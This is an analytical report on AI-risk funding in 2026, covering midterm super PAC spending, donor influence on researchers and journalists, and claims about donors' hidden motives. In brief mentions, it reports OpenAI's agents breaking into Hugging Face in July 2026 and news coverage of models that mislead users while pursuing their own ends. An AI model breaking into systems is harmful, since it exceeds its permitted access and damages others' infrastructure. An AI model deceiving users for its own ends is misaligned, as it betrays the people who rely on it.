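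Newer groups on the safety side care more about who controls AI than about extinction. Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit. Tomorrow Together, led partly by veterans of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, also spent against candidates it considered too close to the industry.

Meta concentrated on state politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned $20 million for a California committee and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in state races. FEC totals for congressional elections therefore leave out most of Meta's effort.

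### How much they spent

The published spending totals differ. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, CNBC analyzed FEC filings up to October 20 and found that the Leading the Future network had spent about $34 million on advertising for and against candidates, while groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $39 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker of FEC data up to November 6, which gives $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the other. The industry's total is lower in the later count, so the two counts evidently include different committees.

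The groups claim to have spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Some of the difference is money that does not appear as federal advertising under a group's own name. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Wiener's campaign for Congress.

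These are large sums for a single issue, but Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, spent $166 million.

### Counting Anthropic's money twice

Whether the AI industry outspent its critics depends on which side Anthropic is counted on. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants stricter campaign finance law, counts Anthropic as part of the industry, along with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz. It reports that the industry's companies and individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Curi reports that "AI safety groups and individual donors" spent $48 million, but does not say whether this includes Anthropic's money. Her figure must include most of what Public First's super PACs spent, because the other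 safety groups had far less than $48 million.

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action announced $80 million at the end of June, when Anthropic had given it only $20 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which suggests that Public First Action has raised about $100 million in total. Guardrails Alliance adds $11.7 million to that side.

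| | Industry | Safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, Anthropic counted as safety | $140 million | $112 million | 44% |
| Money raised, Anthropic counted as industry | $180 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Money spent, Anthropic counted as safety | $54 million | $63 million | 54% |
| Money spent, Anthropic counted as industry | $79 million | $38 million | 32% |

The last two rows use NDTV Profit's totals for the two networks and leave out the smaller groups. The bottom row assigns 40% of Public First's spending to Anthropic, because Anthropic supplied about 40% of its money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million, which implies that this total already included a promise of the July gift. If so, safety's share of the money raised falls to 40% on the first count and 22% on the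 second. Adding the $65 million that Meta planned for state politics would reduce that share further.

Either the safety side slightly outspent its opponents or the industry outspent it by two to one, depending on how one classifies a single company. The second count also rests on a doubtful assumption. Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use its gift on federal elections, so none of the company's money directly paid for advertisements about candidates for Congress. But if Anthropic pays for a group's polling and educational campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The stipulation therefore probably did not prevent the gift from increasing election spending.

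The Campaign Legal Center's count is meant to show how much companies with a stake in AI spend to influence the rules, so it reasonably includes Anthropic. But about $40 million of the $180 million went to the side that supports regulation, so the total overstates spending against regulation by that amount. Citing Curi's figure to show that private citizens are standing up to the industry would also be misleading without mentioning that one of the richest AI companies pays for much of their organization.

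### What the voters saw

Most of the advertising was not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad said voters could trust Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. The safety side's advertising was similar. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an ad that repeated Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First backed.

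A new member of Congress learns very little from winning a campaign like this about what voters want done with AI. The win might still make the member grateful to the donors, or afraid of them.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Think Big's attack ad said that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him, which Popular Information calls inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

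Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Many reports describe this as the industry's greatest victory, although the industry's side spent only about half as much. Without Think Big's ads, Bores might have closed the four-point gap. But according to Weigel, he was far behind when Leading the Future first attacked him in November 2025, and he used the attack to introduce himself as the candidate the industry feared.

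Polls taken during the race do not establish whether the money affected it. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll had Bores narrowly in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%. Each poll favored the side that commissioned it. The spending on both sides may have largely canceled out, or it may have made Bores better known than an assembly member would normally be.

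### The November results

Both networks did much less after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and suggested that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said it preferred primaries because spending does more there to make a candidate known. Both explanations could be true. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees objected.

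| Race | Industry side | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Think Big spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores | Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Florida 25th | Think Big spent $310,000 on Jared Moskowitz (D) during the primaries | Defending Our Values spent nearly $1.6 million to help Scott Singer (R) win his primary | Moskowitz won |
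| Montana 1st | American Mission supported Aaron Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | American Mission supported Laurie Buckhout (R) | Guardrails Alliance opposed her | Buckhout lost |

The Democrat won every November race in this table. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats overall, so party explains these results at least as well as AI money does. The Democrats backed by Public First's network won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. If its spending had been decisive, those Republicans would probably have done better too.

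Success rates are even less informative, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. In one hard race, Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Groups in its network spent $4.8 million on her, by TechCrunch's count, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

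Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record on paper, since all ten candidates they targeted lost, including Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio whom both groups targeted. But nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing against the party. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a better test, because he was a Democrat and lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Guardrails spent $300,000 supporting her, in addition to what it spent against him. The spending may well have affected that result, although one race cannot show how often such spending works.

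### What the winners may do

Money can influence legislators without changing who wins. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the industry's spending was "absolutely working" and predicted that it would pay off in the new Congress. The early evidence is mixed. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 to help Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, who spoke after the vote about preserving innovation and competitiveness, a position close to the group's own. McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida, came out in favor of state AI regulation that its funders oppose.

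Public First supported some candidates who already agreed with it. Wiener, who will now sit in Congress for the San Francisco district that Pelosi represented, had written two AI safety bills before Public First's money reached his campaign. Manny Rutinel, another winner, had worked on Colorado's AI law. The money did not buy their views, but if it helped either man win, it gave someone with those views a vote in Congress, which can matter more than persuading a reluctant member.

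NDTV Profit observes that stopping a law is easier than passing one, because a bill must get through both chambers and avoid a veto. This favors Leading the Future on new safety rules, but it favors Public First on preemption, which the industry needs Congress to pass. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption would normally need 60 votes too.

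### Public opinion, incidents and the companies

The new state laws might have passed without any donors, since most Americans wanted regulation. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, a Gallup poll found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (cited in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By October 2026, 52% of registered voters in CNBC's survey wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not.

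Public opinion does not explain the details of SB 53, though. Voters who dislike data centers or fear for their jobs did not ask legislators to require a published plan on catastrophic risk. People on donor-funded salaries did much of the work of turning a general worry into that requirement. In November, by Gage's count, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those votes show that public anger was strongest over an issue far removed from the subjects of SB 53.

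The security incidents of 2026 came too late to have caused the state laws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, ten months after Newsom signed SB 53 and seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The incidents explain the White House accord much better, since its promise about hacking covers almost exactly what had happened. They also gave officials a reason to listen to warnings that donors had paid people to make for years, so the incidents and the funding partly overlap as explanations.

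The fate of the state bills matches the AI companies' positions most closely. Newsom vetoed the bill that three of the richest companies fought, and the two that became law each had the support of at least one leading company. With only three bills, this could be a coincidence. The companies also do not always get what they want. OpenAI, the president and one of the country's richest super PACs all wanted federal rules to replace state ones, but Congress had still not passed them by the November election.

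## Does the money shape what researchers and journalists say?

Legislators and voters learn much of what they know about AI from researchers and journalists, and the donors who fund AI-risk advocacy also pay some of their salaries. A donor can change what the public hears without telling anyone what to say. Suppose ten researchers study discrimination by today's AI and ten study extinction, and a donor then pays to hire twenty more people to study extinction. Nobody has changed their mind or lost a job, but 30 of the 40 researchers now study extinction, up from 10 of 20. A legislator who consults ten of them at random will probably hear from seven or eight who study extinction, instead of about five.

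Money can also affect people who already have jobs. A researcher who relies on two or three donors for her next grant may avoid topics she thinks they dislike or withhold criticism, even if they would not have minded. This self-censorship is much harder to document than recruitment, because it involves work that was never written or published.

### Recruiting a field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by looking at its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's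 book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading safety research on the community's forums. They write that the FTX Future Fund's grants expanded the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, treats the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture. It would require researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, so that a close-knit group has to persuade people who don't already trust it.

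Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and largely left out others, such as AI ethics, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more uniform than other fields, which also have favorite books and teachers who train their successors. The study also does not separate the effect of the money from the appeal of the ideas.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives survey data on recruitment from the Coefficient Giving team that funds courses, fellowships and student groups. Its author, Asya, is a member of the team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. About 60% named a program or organization that the team was funding. A quarter named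 a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing.

Asya presents these results as a success, but a critic could cite them as evidence of influence. The survey mostly missed people who attended the same programs, found the arguments unconvincing and went into another career, so the 60% is not a conversion rate. People can also overestimate what a program did for them. One person Asya quotes says they would probably have ended up in AI governance even without the Coefficient grant and the fellowship that they describe as very important.

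80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruitment and training, which is the kind of work 80,000 Hours itself does.

People who come through these programs do not all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 specialists, who disagreed more than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked them not to defer to other people's opinions, which probably brought out differences they express less often at work. But the interviewer also asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. Specialists can disagree about that while agreeing that existential risk is the problem to work on, and donors select for that agreement.

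Some researchers think donors also favor particular topics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a model's network, "misguided". He attributes the enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that some academics had embraced the topic because "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

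Hendrycks runs an organization that competes for money from the same donors, so he has a reason to criticize what they fund. Interpretability also attracts scientists who are simply curious about how the models work. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its interpretability work, so donors' enthusiasm did not keep every laboratory committed to the topic.

Researchers who leave donor-funded nonprofits for AI companies may have less freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) quotes a broader charge by two editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who say the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists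 limit what computer scientists can publish. University researchers are freer, but most cannot afford to train the largest models, and federal agencies fund little alignment research. In practice, many people who want to study AI catastrophe have to choose between funding from a company and from a few philanthropists.

### Fear of offending donors

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They thought the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, mixed moral values into what looked like scientific analysis. Cremer then wrote on a forum for effective altruists about how people in the field had reacted to drafts.

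The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had approached about half of them because they expected skepticism. Many reviewers assessed the arguments fairly and improved them. Others alleged that the authors had bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication. Some who wanted to prevent publication also assured the authors that the community welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, senior scholars said privately that people who criticized the movement's central figures could lose their funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources.

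Cremer wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted", but argued that a field in which people have such fears is not free. She did not claim that any donor had made a threat.

Several funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count as a "black mark" in any decision he made. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques.

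These replies make it unlikely that the donors asked anyone to suppress the paper. They cannot fully remove the fear, because a researcher whose application fails rarely knows why. A foundation could test whether the fear is justified by comparing applicants who have publicly criticized it with similar applicants who have not. It would need to publish the results, or let an outsider examine its files.

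Some readers explained the hostile reviews more simply, saying the paper tried to cover too much and asserted more than it argued. That could explain why reviewers disliked it, but not why anyone would advise the authors to stay quiet for the sake of their grants.

One reader argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful wrong arguments by withholding money rather than censoring anyone. Others replied that this would give funders dictatorial power over a field. A third position was that donors may choose the subject but should not judge researchers by their conclusions. For example, an animal charity can reasonably refuse to fund people who don't care about animals, but if it pays only those who reach its preferred conclusion about farming, the research it funds becomes unreliable.

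The same problem could affect estimates of AI risk. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%, for an average of 12%. If a donor renews grants only for the second and third forecasters, the average rises to 17.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The donor may have dropped the first forecaster only because he or she seemed careless.

A group of insiders writing under a pseudonym made a more general accusation in 2023. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* claims that work in the movement usually depends on a small number of closely connected funders, and that "deep" criticism greatly reduces a person's chance of getting money. When a defender asked which critics had suffered serious consequences, the group answered that there are few examples because frightened people do not publish. That is true, but it also means a lack of examples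 can never count against their claim.

Good Ventures' ban on funding rationalist community-building is the clearest known restriction, but it excludes a whole category of work, and there is no sign that the donors meant it to punish a critic.

Money may also lead people to exaggerate their agreement. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025), an effective altruist recalls the months before FTX collapsed, when grants were easy to get, and quotes an April 2022 warning about people boasting online that "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". These are secondhand reports of anonymous boasts, so they don't show how common the pretense was. If it was common, donors, among others, would have overestimated how many people shared their fears.

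### How grantmakers judge proposals

The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, criticized the funders' procedures in seven forum posts in 2025. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He thought the teams were funding the kind of work they understood and the kind of people they knew.

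He looked up the staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and found essentially nobody who had awarded grants outside effective altruism. He also reported that the funders judged most applications for AI governance work without formal written criteria. In an earlier job, he had helped counties distribute money for homelessness services using a public scoring system, which let applicants roughly predict their own scores. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. At the Center for AI Policy, by contrast, he never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to bills his donors expected for $2 million.

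He sent the final post to the five funders a week before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections affected his main point. He headed an advocacy group, so he would have gained if funders had moved money from research to advocacy. He admits that success in AI governance is hard to measure. A scoring system that rewarded whatever is easy to count, such as meetings in Congress, might lead to many pointless meetings. Published criteria would still help applicants see whether a funder was marking them down for disagreeing with it.

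His complaint gives some reason to doubt the critics who say that the funders mainly want power. He thought the funders were spending too much on papers and too little on political influence, and a funder who mainly wanted power would probably have hired more lobbyists.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development have complained instead that the large funders avoided public campaigns to keep their access to AI companies. That motive is plausible for Open Philanthropy, which had openly bought a role overseeing OpenAI with its 2017 grant. The complaint does not apply to the Future of Life Institute or Jaan Tallinn, since both publicly supported a pause in 2023.

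In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser defends quieter methods. He gives credit to people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, rather than to "splashy public communications", and calls public argument a small, though perhaps necessary, part of the work needed. That is a reason to avoid public campaigns even if no company would object. But some behind-the-scenes work also depends on the companies' goodwill, so it is hard to tell whether people avoid public campaigns because they think quieter work is more effective or because they don't want to offend the companies.

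Funders might also have doubted that such campaigns would work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, tested messages about AI and argued that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action. They found that people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Doubts about the campaigns were reasonable in 2025, but by October 2026 about half of the voters in CNBC's survey wanted a pause, so a funder would now find it harder to argue that the public won't listen.

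Open Philanthropy gave money to the Center for AI Safety, whose public statement in May 2023 compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But chief executives of AI companies signed that statement, so the foundation was unlikely to lose any access by supporting the center. The foundation's records of the campaigns it turned down, and the reasons its staff gave at the time, would be better evidence.

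### Reporters on donated salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Bloomberg, *TIME*, *The Guardian*, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times* among the newsrooms that have hosted them. The center had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

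Tarbell says it evaluates applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", and that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Fellows' articles go through the host newsroom's usual fact-checking. The donors choose Tarbell, Tarbell assesses the reporters, and editors at the host newsroom decide what to publish, so a donor who wanted to kill or plant a story would have to get past people at two other organizations.

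The funders' descriptions of Tarbell raise a question about its purpose. Asya lists it among the biggest grantees of the Coefficient team whose job is to increase the number of talented people trying to prevent global catastrophes. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* names it, alongside fellowships for researchers, as a way to build a career in AI safety. A reporter who covers AI companies is not supposed to have a career in AI safety. The funders may simply believe the danger is real and expect accurate reporting to make readers more worried, in which case they would have no need to interfere with any article.

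The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But most of the examples it listed concern harm that AI does now: chatbots that encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted answers, leaks of sensitive data, and the electricity that data centers use. Only the stories about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends clearly match the fear of losing control of AI. Most of these subjects are ones that AI ethics researchers would choose, though they accuse the same donors of distracting people from present harms.

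The newspaper also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Many journalists without such funding write critically about AI companies. Negative headlines also attract more readers, as the newspaper points out. A fair test would compare a newsroom's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived with coverage over the same period at similar newsrooms that never had one.

One case involves a clear conflict of interest. Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection, and the subject was newsworthy because OpenAI had subpoenaed several critics. NBC had taken on the fellow only a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff but can have an AI reporter for free will probably publish more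 about AI than it otherwise would, whatever the reporter thinks.

The critics' evidence about The Argument, a center-left publication, is thinner. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Washington Examiner lists three later articles: one in favor of letting people sue AI companies, one about ChatGPT and the end of learning, and a favorable review of a book on AI and human extinction. It is hard to judge influence from three articles without knowing how many The Argument published in total or what views its writers held before the grant. The grant's stated purpose was not AI, and many publications reviewed books on the subject.

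Transformer, which covers AI policy, is a useful test because Coefficient is its primary funder. Its article on insularity disclosed the funding, described the marriages and friendships that connect grantmakers with researchers, and warned that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Transformer has also criticized AI safety super PACs for hiding their donors. Coefficient's money evidently does not prevent unwelcome reporting. But in both articles Transformer urged the field to do its work better, without saying that the work is mistaken. A stricter test would be whether a publication that came to regard human extinction from AI as a fantasy could keep its grant.

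### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and disputes it. If talk of extinction does distract people from those risks, AI-risk funders have unintentionally harmed efforts to address them. Such talk could divert public concern, money or politicians' time, and researchers have tested the effect on public concern most directly.

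*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its present dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

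Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how great the impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have given lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
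| Capability, 1–5 scale | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, about three would pass that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values to make the test stricter.

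Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only one is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, very narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June with a larger sample. But June was not an exact repeat, because each participant rated every statement rather than one per category as in May, so the May result deserves another test.

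The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants in every group still considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

Five headlines on one day are a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the participants had signed up to take paid surveys. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page and has to choose. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. That statement is more cautious than the article's title, and much more cautious than *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

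The experiments did not examine how foundations allocate grants. Loi and colleagues worry that risks such as emotional manipulation by AI can be neglected when existential-risk research takes up much of the money for alignment. But donors give much of that money because they fear extinction. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI risk, they might well spend more on malaria or pandemics and nothing extra on algorithmic discrimination. To show that work on catastrophe takes money from work on present harms, a critic would need to find a foundation or public agency that cut grants for the second to fund the first.

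Talented people may be easier to divert than money. A computer science student who joins a campus AI safety group might otherwise have studied discrimination or worked on advertising software. Coefficient surveyed people about what had influenced their careers, but their answers don't show what they would have done instead.

The evidence on politicians' time is mixed. Newsom's other AI bills and the civil-rights provisions of Biden's order suggest that catastrophic risk did not push out everything else. Britain's 2023 summit supports the critics better, because its organizers had little time and devoted it to the most advanced models. But without the fear of catastrophe, Sunak might not have called a summit on AI. A researcher could learn more by counting the committee hearings and staff hours that a legislature spent on each kind of harm before and after 2023, and checking whether work on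 present harms fell or only grew more slowly.

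## Can a hidden motive be inferred from this evidence?

Critics who allege a hidden motive infer it from what outsiders can see, since they have not produced a private message in which a major donor admits to using AI risk as a pretext. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* describes safety advocates as "quietly advancing a hyper political project" whose goal is "complete control" over AI. These critics usually argue from the advocates' ties to one another, the timing of events, who stands to gain, or secrecy.

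### Ties, timing, benefits and secrecy

*Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) calls the people who run AI safety organizations "for all intents and purposes, a clan" and dismisses their independence as "entirely made up". The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes a similar argument against METR, which tests AI models. METR grew out of a center led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was close to effective altruism as a student. The memo that circulated in the White House similarly cited the Amodei family's marriages.

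Ties like these matter because an evaluator may go easy on a friend, and people who know each other can easily plan things together. But the ties don't reveal a motive, since friends can share a sincere fear as readily as an ambition. The size of the donors' spending doesn't reveal one either. Roytburg (2025) reports that David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a shadow network. Spending that much would show that donors can afford a campaign, but donors who feared extinction would spend it too.

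The physician Robert Malone and his wife Jill Glasspool Malone trace donors' money through researchers, fellowships and journalism programs, but concede, "None of this requires a conspiracy". They argue that people can sincerely hold a belief while working for institutions built around it, and that over time this can make a philosophical argument look like a scientific consensus. A map of ties supports this structural criticism much better than it supports a claim of hidden motive.

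Timing can be good evidence of coordination when events happen too close together to be a coincidence. But the events may also share a cause. After a bridge collapses, engineers, legislators and lawyers all speak up in the same week without having planned it. Even proof of coordination would not show a hidden motive, because sincere campaigners also coordinate.

Arguments about who benefits also leave the motive unproven. The Dossier claims that Amodei wants an AI cartel because smaller companies could not afford to comply with the rules he proposes. But a dentist who earns money from treating tooth decay may still be sincere when she warns about sugar. Her income is a reason to check what she does when honest advice would cost her money. In most versions of this argument, the beneficiary is Anthropic, so a critic of the donors also has to show how they would gain, for instance through their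 shareholdings.

Secrecy shows that somebody preferred not to be known. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months without saying who had promised most of it. Glasspool Malone and Malone report that Kevin Bass, one of the influencers who looked into the field's funding that September, could match only one grant to that period, $350,000 from the Packard Foundation. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes Irreplaceable, a protest group that pays organizers $2,000 a week and names no donors. The group's origins were hardly hidden, though, since the day before its launch the founder of an AI safety fellowship publicly told effective altruists that it had started at the Center for AI Safety.

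A power-seeking donor might want anonymity. So might a sincere one who had read the *New York Post*'s story about Nate Soares's private life.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then leading them to "AI doomerism". If that is true, recruits have a fair complaint. But it would mean that the leaders used global poverty to hide a worry about AI, which is the reverse of using AI risk as a pretext. If they hid the worry because it sounds strange, they probably held it.

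### Origins, truth and trust

Strom reproduces a post from the magazine *Spiked* that calls superintelligent AI "a myth pushed by the Silicon Valley cult of Effective Altruism". Rejecting the idea because of who promotes it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Suppose a chemist paid by a water company finds lead in a rival's water. The company has a selfish reason to publicize the result, but only another test can show whether the lead is there. Likewise, proof that Dustin Moskovitz wanted power would not show that AI is safe.

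The fallacy works in the other direction too, because a sincere person can be wrong. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that his beliefs were real. A commenter on Althouse (2026), *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, then asked, "So what if he believes it?" and pointed out that people who take part in a coordinated campaign may believe every word of it.

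It is reasonable to consider motive when deciding whose word to take. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, calls AI companies flawed messengers about AI risk because one can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking regulatory capture. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Such disclosures help most when readers cannot check a claim themselves. For example, an evaluator with access to a laboratory could publish three alarming results and omit thirty dull ones without writing anything false. If other researchers can repeat the experiments, the evaluator's motives matter much less.

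### Motives people hide from themselves

In their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson make the best general case for suspecting hidden motives. They argue that people compete for status and allies under social norms that punish open selfishness. A person who knows his own selfish motive may give it away, so he deceives others better if he believes in a nobler one. Simler and Hanson think human brains evolved to keep some motives out of consciousness for this reason. They cite experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When researchers showed an instruction only to the right hemisphere, patients obeyed it but invented a reason for doing so, because the left hemisphere controls speech and had not seen the instruction.

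They look for everyday behavior that the stated motive explains badly. Few heart patients, for example, would pay even $50 to learn the death rates at nearby hospitals, which is odd if people want medicine only to stay alive. Charity donors give more when others are watching and seldom check what their money achieved.

Someone who gives away billions probably enjoys being admired or having senators return his calls. But Simler and Hanson's theory applies equally to the senators, to journalists who expose the donor, and to people who endow hospitals and opera houses, so it gives no reason to suspect AI-risk funders more than anyone else. It also doesn't show that these funders secretly want power over AI. Its account of charity suggests that donors want to look generous and impress their friends. Donors who measure results carefully are also less like the typical giver Simler and Hanson describe,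 although careful measurement may be what impresses other effective altruists.

Self-deception does weaken one defense of the funders, which is that they are sincere. A donor could sincerely believe he was acting for safety and still drift toward whichever safety policies gave him the most influence. Instead of asking whether he was sincere, a critic would learn more by studying decisions in which he had to choose between safety and influence.

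### How far should a grant raise suspicion?

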